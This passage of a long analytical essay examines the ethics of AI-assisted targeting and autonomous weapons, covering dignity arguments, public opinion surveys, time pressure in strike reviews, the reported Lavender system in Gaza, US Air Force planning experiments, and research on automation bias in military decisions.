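Sparrow sees a difficulty in this argument. Unless the machine is a moral agent, it is a tool, and the person who sent it does the killing. That person may not know who will die, but an officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away rarely knows either, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. If those weapons are compatible with respect, it is hard to see why an autonomous weapon is not. Jenkins and Purves, in a reply to *Robots and respect*, conclude that the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is an illusion.

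Sparrow notes that the comparison could also make people less comfortable with the older weapons. Most states have banned mines designed to be set off by a person, but not those meant for vehicles. The ban was mainly a response to civilian harm, but Sparrow's own reactions follow a similar distinction. In the Jacobin interview, Sparrow found it hard to worry much about a modern anti-tank mine that can tell an armoured vehicle from a tractor, and easier to see something wrong with an AI like Claude choosing targets. Some proposed laws would likewise ban autonomous weapons only if they are aimed at people.

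An artillery crew that fires at a hill because enemy soldiers are on it does not assess each soldier. Software that rates 10,000 villagers by their phone calls and travel compares every one of them with a profile of people to kill, which is much closer to what Heyns describes. This can happen even when a person approves each attack. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* suggests that people who act on a decision-support system's output still respect those affected. That is true if an officer looks into the villager's case, but hardly if the officer sees only a name and a score.

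Another objection is that the people at risk may not care about this kind of respect. A villager choosing between a careful machine and a careless platoon would probably choose the machine. *Robots and respect* discusses Brian Williams's argument that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to the Pakistani army's far more destructive operations. Sparrow replies that such consent is coerced. The villagers did not ask for a war, and an attacker who offers them a choice of dangers cannot use their answer as a justification.

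The reply is sound about the war, but less so about the choice of weapon. A prisoner's preference for one cell over another is a good reason to provide the preferred cell, even though it does not justify the imprisonment. Jenkins and Purves argue similarly that if an army may send soldiers, and autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians, using the weapons is consistent with respect. Filler adds that commanders who reject a system that would spare civilians, in order to avoid guilt themselves, are also responsible for the deaths that follow.

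Sparrow's stronger argument is that an army that fields a machine it expects to kill civilians wrongly needs a better defence than that its soldiers would kill more. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten fighters cannot defend himself by saying that others kill three, because he could have killed none. But the army, unlike the soldier, may have no option that kills none. If it must choose between two deaths and three, insisting on the method that kills three is hard to defend as respect for the third person.

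That does not settle the dignity argument, because enemy fighters have dignity too, as the villagers do. Greater accuracy is good for civilians, but it makes fighters more likely to die. Asaro's claim that a person should weigh each killing covers fighters as well. A commander might therefore accept machine decisions where they would save many civilians, and still think that those decisions wrong the fighters who are killed.

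### Systematic killing

Neil Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), challenge the assumption, which Arkin shares, that calmer killing is better. They argue that some of the worst killing in history was systematic, not frenzied, and that autonomous weapons encourage people to place a lower moral value on their targets and erode the moral agency of those who kill. In *On the new demise of ethics* (2025), Schwarz also fears that the loss of ethical thinking in war may spread to the rest of public life.

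With software like Maven, one person might label a truck, another choose the missile and a third approve the strike. All three can do their jobs well without thinking about the driver, and a supervisor who counts completed targets gives them little reason to.

The historical comparison has limits. The officials who organised massacres wanted to kill civilians, whereas an army that follows the law uses its procedures partly to protect them. A list of hospitals that must not be attacked is also systematic, and it works best when staff apply it without passion. Things other than software can also lower the value people place on a life. The US government, for example, loosened its rules on civilian harm in Somalia before Maven arrived there. Renic and Schwarz identify a real danger, but whether AI makes it worse is an empirical question. One test would be whether armies that adopt such software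 go on to accept more civilian deaths per target, or to count more kinds of people as targets.

### What people in nine countries think

Sparrow's 2016 article ultimately rests the case on custom. What counts as respect depends partly on shared understandings, as it does with the dead. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes no pain, but it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. Sparrow argues that sending a robot to kill people expresses a similar contempt, and he makes public opinion part of the argument by citing a survey in which the public was hostile to the idea.

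*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides much broader evidence. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adult internet users for the study between January and March 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate").

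Three of the uses were not lethal: finding enemy supply routes in satellite images, recommending safe evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three uses were identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and running a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The survey also asked people how much they agreed, again from 1 to 7, with several statements, for example that machines should never decide about life and death without human control. The table gives average answers from five of the countries.

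| | AI identifies air-strike targets | AI destroys enemy units without human intervention | Machines should never decide on life and death without human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| United States | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| Spain | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| Taiwan | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

In all nine countries, people preferred the non-lethal uses and liked the fully autonomous system least. But that system's average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom. People in these countries also agreed strongly that machines should never make such decisions without human control. Many people apparently accept this principle but make exceptions, at least for a weapon that the question describes as defensive and aimed at enemy units.

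Jungherr and colleagues also found that the strongest predictor of support across all six uses was a belief that AI benefits society. Each extra point on that scale was associated with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 for each point of willingness to use military force. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy barely predicted overall support, though it predicted lower support for the fully autonomous system. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more favourable to its military use, perhaps because they did not want their country to lack something so powerful.

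These answers probably reflect first impressions more than settled views. In France, about a third of respondents gave no rating for the autonomous system. The survey did not include Ukraine, Russia or Israel, where people have more experience of such weapons. Its question about the autonomous system did not mention civilians or mistakes.

Even a perfect survey would not settle the moral question, because a majority can be wrong about what it owes to strangers, and most respondents were not the people such a weapon would kill. The results matter more for Sparrow's argument from custom, but they give it only partial support. If disrespect depends on custom, autonomous weapons will also become less disrespectful as people get used to them, even though the fighter facing one will have no more chance of being heard. Heyns and Asaro avoid this problem because their claim does not depend on what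 most people think. But they then have to show, without relying on polls, why a person's dignity requires another human being to consider the killing.

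## How speed reduces the time for judgement

Nobody can consider a killing properly without time to look at the evidence, and armed forces are trying hard to save time. Their reasoning usually starts from the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), US Air Force colonel John Boyd's model of combat. In the case of the truck beside the farmhouse, the army observes it with a drone, orients by working out what the truck is and what it may do next, decides whether to strike, and fires. The truck's crew go through the same steps when they hear the drone, realise that someone has seen them, decide to leave and drive off. If they finish before the army does, the truck will be gone when the missile lands.

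An article on DVIDS, the US military's media service, defines "decision advantage" as the ability to make better and faster decisions than an opponent, but speed can conflict with quality. According to Computer Weekly's *Military AI caught in tension between speed and control*, Rupert Jones, a British major general, told a panel in 2025 that an enemy who decides faster will probably gain the momentum even if its decisions are imperfect. That may well be true of choosing which bridge to cross, but a quick, imperfect decision about who is in a farmhouse can kill a family.

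### Imposed and chosen time pressure

Time pressure can come from the threat or from the attacker's own plans. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) calls the shortage of time "inherent" in the first case and "induced" when superiors push people to keep up with the software.

If a missile flying at 300 metres a second comes over the horizon 27 kilometres from a ship, the crew have 90 seconds before it hits. David Whetham and Kenneth Payne, on the blog Defence in Depth, point out that many defensive systems would be too slow to work if a person had to monitor them and intervene. A crew therefore have good reason to let a gun like the Phalanx fire by itself. Waiting could sink the ship, shooting down the missile kills nobody on board it, and the crew can decide beforehand when to switch the gun on.

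Even an imposed deadline does not always justify leaving a person out of the decision to fire. Whetham and Payne recall Admiral Woodward, who commanded the British fleet in the Falklands War of 1982. An aircraft that appeared hostile approached on an intercept course, and both the law and the rules of engagement allowed Woodward to shoot, but he held fire. The aircraft was a Brazilian airliner flying from Durban to Rio de Janeiro. A system that fired at anything matching that profile and course would have shot it down.

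Nuclear early warning is harder still, because missiles typically arrive less than 30 minutes after launch. Supporters of AI hope that it will detect launches sooner and give leaders more time to decide. Amoroso and colleagues doubt this. Software that is accurate on average can still raise a false alarm on a given day, and it may make mistakes no person would, for reasons nobody can readily see, so someone would have to check its warning. If the software saved four minutes and the check took six, leaders would have two minutes less to decide than before.

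It would be reckless not to check whether a warning is real, because every warning of a nuclear missile attack so far has been false. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov refused to believe a warning on his screen. Governments can also give themselves more time in advance by having missile submarines that would survive a first strike, because they then do not have to respond before the warheads land.

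Time pressure is a much weaker reason to remove the person from the decision when the attacker chooses it, because the attacker can slow down. Some cases fall in between. If the crew of a rocket truck are raising the launcher, rockets may be in the air within two minutes, and people in the next town could die if the army waits. If the crew have parked for the night, the army has hours to decide, no matter how many strikes its commander wants before dawn.

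### How many minutes each target gets

The number of reviewers an army needs depends on how fast it plans to strike. If it plans to strike 1,000 targets in 24 hours and wants two people to review each one separately for 30 minutes, the reviews will take 1,000 × 2 × 0.5 = 1,000 person-hours. Spread over 24 hours, that requires about 42 reviewers on duty at all times, or 126 people working in three eight-hour shifts.

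With a fixed number of reviewers, the time for each review is

minutes per review = (reviewers on duty × minutes available) / (targets × reviews per target).

Ten reviewers have 10 × 1,440 = 14,400 minutes between them in a day, or about seven minutes for each of 2,000 reviews. In seven minutes an officer can open the file and watch some of the video, but probably can't get another pass from the drone. Hiring more reviewers would not fix that if the army has too few drones. The example is plausible, since US forces struck about half as many targets a day in Iran.

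Preparation greatly reduces the number of reviewers needed during the war. If staff have already reviewed 800 of the 1,000 targets in the months before it, the other 200 need only 200 person-hours, which ten reviewers can manage. But the old files also need checking. Five minutes on each of the 800 adds about 67 hours, so the army needs 12 reviewers on duty. If it skips these checks, it relies on an outdated judgement about the site, as the CIA did with the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

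Reviewing targets in advance works better for bridges and radar stations than for people. An analyst can establish months before a strike that a building is a missile depot, but nobody can know that early which families will be sheltering next door when it is hit. People therefore need some time close to the strike to judge proportionality, even for a target that has been on the list for years.

### Lavender

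Israel's bombing of Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 is the main reported case of a military choosing its own pace. Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets in the war for *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. They said a system called Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks, and marked their homes as well.

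Woodcock and Rehak (2026), in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, explain that Lavender gives everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. The score measures how closely a person's phone records, movements, payments and family ties resemble those of a small number of confirmed militants. This method, positive-unlabelled learning, uses no confirmed civilians as examples, so a high score shows only how much someone resembles known militants. The army can then set a threshold and treat everyone above it as a target.

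According to Abraham, officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had picked someone. An officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to check that it was a man. At that rate, one person could approve 1,000 targets in under six hours. The army knew that the system made errors in about 10 per cent of cases. The army usually bombed the men at home at night, with their families there, and used a program called Where's Daddy? to learn when they had come in.

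If the 10 per cent held across the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, though the list is not a count of people killed. By the threshold rule, attacking everyone on such a list without checking is better than attacking no one only if killing the wrong man is less than nine times as bad as missing a junior militant. The case for attacking is weaker still if the strikes also kill relatives. The Guardian's report, which the AI Incident Database has archived, cites two officers who said they were allowed to kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant.

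All six officers are anonymous. Four of them gave the figure of 37,000, but only one gave the figure of 20 seconds, which may not describe how others worked.

The Israeli army disputes the account. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports that the army rejected "outright" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people. Its spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended Lavender as a database, according to UPI (2024). *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) reports that Israel has likened the system to a glorified Excel sheet and says a person must approve every lethal action. The Conversation quotes the army's statement that analysts "must conduct independent examinations", but this rule does not establish how long they spent examining each target.

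Further testimony came out in September 2026 in *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor based on interviews with 24 Israeli military and intelligence insiders. The title is a Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. News' *Oscar-winning directors NAZA reveals secret Israeli military systems behind Gaza killings* (2026) reports that the insiders describe the army striking suspected low-ranking Hamas members at home, knowing that relatives would die. Officers hacked the men's phones to locate them and sometimes listened to them talking with their wives and children until shortly before the attack. Officers had time to listen in those cases, so haste cannot fully explain the deaths.

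Some evidence suggests that the pressure for speed came partly from the prime minister. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, said the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and Halevi replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. "I don't care about targets," Netanyahu reportedly said. By the 35th day, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014.

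The reviewers were also under pressure. Amoroso and colleagues quote a source who compared the work to a factory and said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated.

In *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza*, Neustein (2026) argues that circumstances forced Israel to use Lavender. Lebanon24 summarises the reasons: Hamas held more than 240 hostages, the United States and European countries were pressing Israel to finish quickly, and Israel faced attacks from Lebanon, Yemen and Iran while relying on reservists it could not keep on duty for years. Matching phone records, surveillance and faces by hand would have taken too long, and without the software the army might have used cruder methods.

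These were real reasons to want a short war, but they didn't require the army to decide within seconds whether to kill a junior militant asleep at home. The point about cruder methods assumes that the army would have carried out just as many strikes with them. The time available also weakens Neustein's argument. Fifteen thousand targets in 35 days is about 430 a day. Giving each two half-hour reviews would have taken 18 reviewers on duty around the clock, or 54 people in three shifts. Some targets would have needed far more than an hour, and trained analysts were scarce, but a large army could have spent more than 20 seconds on each target. One of Abraham's officers, quoted in Common Dreams, gave a franker reason: checking whether a suspected junior militant was a legitimate target was not worth the manpower and time.

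Amoroso and colleagues conclude that the reported practice broke the rule on precautions, and that accepting a 10 per cent error rate also breached distinction and proportionality. An error rate alone cannot prove a breach, because every way of fighting produces some errors. The argument about precautions is stronger, because the law requires feasible care and a longer look seems to have been feasible.

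### Plans in eight seconds

The US Air Force has run a series of experiments, called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), to measure how much AI can speed up planning. Software teams built tools for a narrow planning task, and the Air Force compared the results with those of military staff. In the first experiment, in 2025, it reported that planning was seven times faster, with no increase in mistakes. The table gives results from the next two experiments.

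| Experiment | People | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025: plans produced | 3 in about 16 minutes | 10 in about 8 seconds |
| September 2025: time taken | about 19 minutes | under 1 minute |
| September 2025: share of plans that were viable | 48 per cent | 97 per cent (best tool) |

The July experiment involved matching aircraft and weapons to targets that someone had already chosen. Breaking Defense calculated in *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that the tools produced plans 400 times faster. Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, reports that Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, spoke of recommendations that came 16 times faster. The size of the gain therefore depends heavily on what one counts.

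Accounts of the errors also differ. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software was about as accurate as people, but that in one case only 70 per cent of its recommendations were valid and a single adjustment would have raised that above 90 per cent. Major General Robert Claude told Breaking Defense that some plans were not viable. The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, and a tired officer could easily miss them.

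Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the best tool clearly beat the staff in September. The comparison put the staff at a disadvantage. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately put them under stress and gave them problems outside their training, while the winning company had tidied all the data for its software. Drafting plans is also only one of 13 steps towards an order that a force can carry out, and Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

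A larger experiment in May 2026 linked the steps of identifying what is there, matching weapons to it and drafting plans. One officer told DefenseScoop that the team could now do five or six tasks in the time one used to take, which was up to an hour. The Air Force was still analysing the data.

Faster drafting puts pressure on whoever checks the result to work faster too. Suppose staff take 16 minutes to write a plan by hand, and an officer needs ten minutes to check one that software has drafted in eight seconds. The army saves nearly six minutes, and even instant software would save only another eight seconds, so any large further saving has to come from shortening the check. Volume also limits checking. Two companies in the July experiment each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. No commander will read 300 plans, so the software's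 ranking largely determines which ones a person reads.

### Whether the slower side loses

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that this speed is a reason to take the person out of some decisions. AI can cut the time for the observe and orient steps almost to nothing, but the whole cycle still runs at human speed as long as a person decides. An enemy that lets its machines decide will run at machine speed and could win. Keith Dear, an executive at Fujitsu, told the 2025 panel that keeping someone in the loop as warfare speeds up would be "a choice to lose".

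The article is strongest on cyberattacks, where attackers now exploit some newly disclosed software flaws within a day, and its author is much more cautious about lethal force. It also argues that a person reviewing a machine's targets must either redo the machine's work, which defeats much of the purpose of using AI, or not redo it, which defeats much of the purpose of having a reviewer. However, checking a target is often much quicker than finding it. For example, software may scan a whole district to find one truck, and an officer can then spend ten minutes checking who lives beside it.

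The competitive argument is strongest where the threat imposes the deadline. When two fleets are firing missiles at each other, the one that waits for a person to approve each defensive shot may sink. The argument is much weaker where the attacker chooses the pace, as in a strike on a depot that has stood for ten years or on a man asleep in bed. In many strikes, human review isn't the slowest part of the cycle. If a bomber needs 40 minutes to reach the target, a 30-minute review can take place on the way without delaying the attack.

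Competition can force an army to act faster than it would choose to. If enemy launcher crews learn to fire and leave within three minutes, an army that needs ten minutes to strike will never hit them before they move. This is a reason to act quickly against those launchers while they are firing, but it does not extend to everything else on the target list.

Dear compares war with stock trading, which people have largely left to computers because they are faster. The comparison also illustrates the danger, because on 6 May 2010 automated trading helped to drive American share prices down by about 9 per cent and back up within minutes. Exchanges cancelled thousands of trades, and regulators later extended the rules that halt trading when prices move too fast. Armies at war have no similar authority to halt the fighting, and nobody can undo a strike that has landed.

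Speed also allows a mistake to be repeated more times before anyone notices it. If a software flaw makes 5 per cent of targets wrong and takes a day to discover, an army striking 1,000 targets a day will have made 50 wrongful attacks by then, while an army striking 50 will have made two or three. People can discover the flaw only if someone checks the results. TRT Haber, summarising Ben Daniel's investigation, reports that the Israeli army recorded as a terrorist everyone it killed after Lavender had marked them. An army cannot learn from such records how often the software was wrong.

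## What people do when a machine recommends a target

An officer who has ten minutes to examine a target may still approve it without examining it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Either can lead an officer to kill a farmer who is carrying irrigation pipe under a tarpaulin in his truck. The officer may believe a label that wrongly says "launcher", or ignore a correct warning that the load is pipe.

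### How approval becomes passive

If the software draws a box around the truck before the officer has looked at the picture, the officer tends to ask whether the box is right instead of what is in the farmyard, and a long shape is easier to see as a launcher once the software has labelled it as one. The software also determines which of the district's trucks the officer sees. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a screen on which AI highlights a single building while the aircraft overhead have only minutes of fuel left. The commander can refuse to strike that building, but has had no chance to weigh the options the software left out.

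A stream of nominations can also lead officers to ask only whether each strike would be lawful, and not whether it is worth making. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, points out that the law permits attacks on lawful targets without requiring them, and that armies often hold back for moral or practical reasons. Human analysts might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, whereas AI might produce 50 a day.

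Approving a recommended target is usually less work than refusing it. Approval may take one click, while a refusal can mean looking for contrary evidence, asking for a drone that another unit wants, and explaining to a superior why a target with a score of 0.94 has not been attacked. An officer who approves a target that turns out to be a farmer can point to the software, but has to answer alone if a refused target later fires rockets. Supervisors who can only stop a weapon have a further reason to stay passive, because people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action, according to research cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026).

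Reliable software can make people less attentive, because someone who has checked 500 correct labels has learned that checking rarely finds an error. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

Suppose software gets 100 of 1,000 targets wrong, and wary officers catch 60 of the mistakes, so 40 get through. A better version gets only ten wrong, but the officers have come to trust it and catch two, so eight get through. The better software leads to fewer wrongful strikes, but the army would be wrong to keep treating the officers as its main safeguard, because they now stop two mistakes instead of 60.

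Checking is also a skill that fades without use. An analyst who spends two years confirming boxes gets little practice at finding launchers in raw video, and will be less help when snow confuses the software. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes armies' hope that software will handle technical detail and leave people more time for larger questions such as compliance with the law. But the legal judgement about the truck depends on a technical detail, whether the shape is a launcher or a pipe. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) discusses "moral deskilling", the worry that people who leave ethical choices to machines become worse at making them. Both declines would take months or years to appear, longer than most experiments last.

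### From the cockpit to simulated drone strikes

Much of the research on automation bias goes back to an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999). Volunteers did a simulated flying task, some with ordinary instruments alone and others with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to give an alert, its users missed events that people without it noticed. When the aid gave wrong advice, they often followed it even though fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

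When someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert, psychologists call it an error of omission. For example, an officer may overlook a family in a farmyard because the software drew no box around them. Acting on the machine's wrong advice is an error of commission, as when an officer bombs a load of pipe because the software labelled it a launcher.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied the same question in simulated killing. Participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each. Every picture carried a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible agreed or disagreed at random. Participants, who had been warned that mistakes could kill children, then answered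 again and chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers ran the experiment once in a university laboratory and once online.

| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions to kill or spare reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

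The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized robot in the room was no more persuasive than one on a screen, and even a machine that displayed its answers in a text box led online participants to reverse 65.1 per cent of the identifications it contradicted.

Changing an answer was not foolish in itself. Participants never learned who had been right, and the online group rated the robot as more capable than themselves. Suppose a person who is right 72 per cent of the time believes that the robot is right 85 per cent of the time, and that the two make their mistakes independently. When they disagree on a question with two possible answers, exactly one of them is right:

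- the person is right and the robot wrong: 0.72 × 0.15 = 0.108
- the robot is right and the person wrong: 0.28 × 0.85 = 0.238.

The chance that the robot is right is therefore 0.238 / (0.108 + 0.238), or about 69 per cent, and the person should switch. In fact the robot was right only half the time, so a person with that record who ignored it would have been right in 72 per cent of the disagreements. The participants mistakenly assumed that an adviser of unknown accuracy was more skilled than they were. Officers are in the same position if nobody has told them how accurate their software is where they are using it.

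Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task did not resemble real targeting, caused little stress and involved no experts. But it did show that people tended to defer when they were unsure. In the laboratory, participants who kept their answer after the robot disagreed had initially been 66 per cent confident on average, compared with 49 per cent for those who changed it.

### Knowledge of AI and military training

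Knowing a little about AI may make people rely on it more. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI system or a human analyst then gave them advice that was randomly right or wrong, and they could change their answer.

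After AI advice, the estimated chance of switching answers was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. The differences are modest, and few participants were at the top of the scale; only 25 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Some of the switches were improvements, because some of the advice was right.

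Kahn and colleagues later gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the civilians 9.0 per cent. When only the rounds in which the AI was wrong were counted, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after allowing for differences such as age and practice scores.

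The cadets also changed their answer more often when the instructions said that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when they said it was still being tested (4.6 per cent). This made little difference to the civilians.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain these results, but say they cannot prove it. West Point selects its cadets, fewer than half of those invited took part, and those who did took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar. The cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77 per cent of the aircraft in practice rounds, while the civilians identified 52 per cent, which is close to guessing.

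Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds, almost the same as the civilians' 45.1 per cent. They conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to take good advice. The figure probably overstates how often anyone refused help, because about half the advice was correct, and a rate of 44.4 per cent across all rounds would mean that the cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct suggestions.

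A more likely explanation is that the count includes cadets who were already right and kept their answer when the AI agreed with them. The total of 516 rounds fits this explanation, because 236 cadets with five easy rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice per round would receive advice of any kind in about 524 rounds. Kahn and colleagues caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the machine.

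### When soldiers trust the machine less

The largest recent experiment with military personnel found the opposite of automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, describes two experiments that tested a replica of a real targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, and that the gap was especially wide when many civilians were likely to be harmed. More detailed information about the target closed the gap. According to the study's abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), this detail also led participants to evaluate the software's advice more thoughtfully.

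This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer proposes. It is weaker evidence that they were wrong to hesitate, because people who approve fewer strikes on a machine's word than on a person's may trust the machine too little or the person too much. Explanations that make officers readier to approve a strike help only if the recommendation is correct. A clear list of phone calls and visits could make a commander's innocent brother look more like a fighter.

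The finding is hard to reconcile with the 20-second reviews that one officer described in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably incorrect. It is also possible that the same officers would behave differently if a superior were demanding more targets.

In Australia, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found that AI labels had no significant effect on officer cadets' decisions to shoot. The cadets watched video clips of a person approaching Australian soldiers and decided whether to shoot by clicking a mouse. The person carried a gun in some clips and a camera or phone in others. Labels on the screen were correct, incorrect or absent. The researchers found no significant effect among the first 54 cadets and suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need the labels, so they darkened and blurred it for another 27. The labels still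 made no significant difference.

With only 27 people in the blurred round, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the cadets apparently relied on what they could see. This protected them from wrong labels but also kept correct labels from reducing their mistakes. In one set of clips, they made mistakes more often when the person held a camera than when he held a rifle.

The contrast with Holbrook's participants, who had only a brief memory to go on, suggests that people defer to a machine mainly when they cannot judge for themselves. Armies most want software in those same cases, such as when the object of interest fills a tiny fraction of a satellite image.

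Advice can also change moral judgements. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets spent three months of command exercises with either a robot or a human adviser. They then faced a fictional war in which they could save all the civilians, with about 6 million deaths, save all the soldiers, with about 4 million deaths, or choose one of three compromises. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser and 10 of the 21 with a human one changed their answers. The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answers again.

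Sixteen of the 30 gave the same answer at the end as at the start. Across the whole group, 19 finished more protective of civilians than they began, and only one finished less so. The experiment had no group that answered three times without advice, and the advice to protect civilians always came last, so some cadets may have changed their answers because they had thought again. Changing one's mind after hearing an argument is also not automation bias. Several cadets advised by a robot openly resisted its advice, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer."

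Together, the experiments of 2025 and 2026 suggest that reliance on machines can change with training and with what the screen shows. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* likewise found that American service members' trust in AI-enhanced weapons depended on technical specifications, perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight. The experiments do not confirm that military personnel defer to machines as readily as Holbrook's volunteers did.

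The way a system presents its advice can help people resist bad advice. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which researchers reduced overreliance by making people think more analytically. Two ways to do this are to make people deliberate before they see the machine's answer and to show the answer only if they ask. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs get users to verify the output independently. According to the same review, explanations that are simplistic or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, so adding an explanation to a targeting screen may not improve the decision.

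### The Patriot batteries and the USS Vincennes

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should have answered, but it got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed, so the screen showed a missile heading for the battery.

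The crew concluded that they were under attack and fired. They had about a minute to decide, and lacked communications equipment that would have given them a fuller picture of the airspace. This looks like an error of commission, but there was little evidence against the classification for the crew to overlook. Horowitz and Kahn blame both human and machine failures, including an organisational practice of defaulting to automated settings. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that if an army's procedures tell people to trust a system more than it deserves, the fault lies with those who wrote the procedures.

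The usual counterexample is from 3 July 1988, when the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues describe this as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output.

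The US Navy's investigation found that Aegis had recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code. Crew members nevertheless told the captain that it was descending towards the ship, and one reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The system supplied the correct altitude and code, but the crew had to work out the type of aircraft from them. The investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort the data unconsciously.

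The crew of the Vincennes therefore misread their instruments more than they refused a machine's advice, a clear example of what Arkin calls scenario fulfilment. An automated announcement of "probable airliner, climbing" might have saved the passengers if the crew had believed it. A similarly confident but incorrect announcement helped to kill the crew of the Tornado.

### What the laboratory cannot show

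Nobody in these experiments could kill anyone by making a mistake. Real stakes might make officers check more carefully, as the Israeli participants' caution about civilian deaths suggests, or they might narrow attention, as they seem to have done on the Vincennes. Fatigue is just as hard to reproduce. The West Point test took a median of 12 minutes, while Ramos's Rangers had been fighting for 20 hours when they fired on the wrong position.

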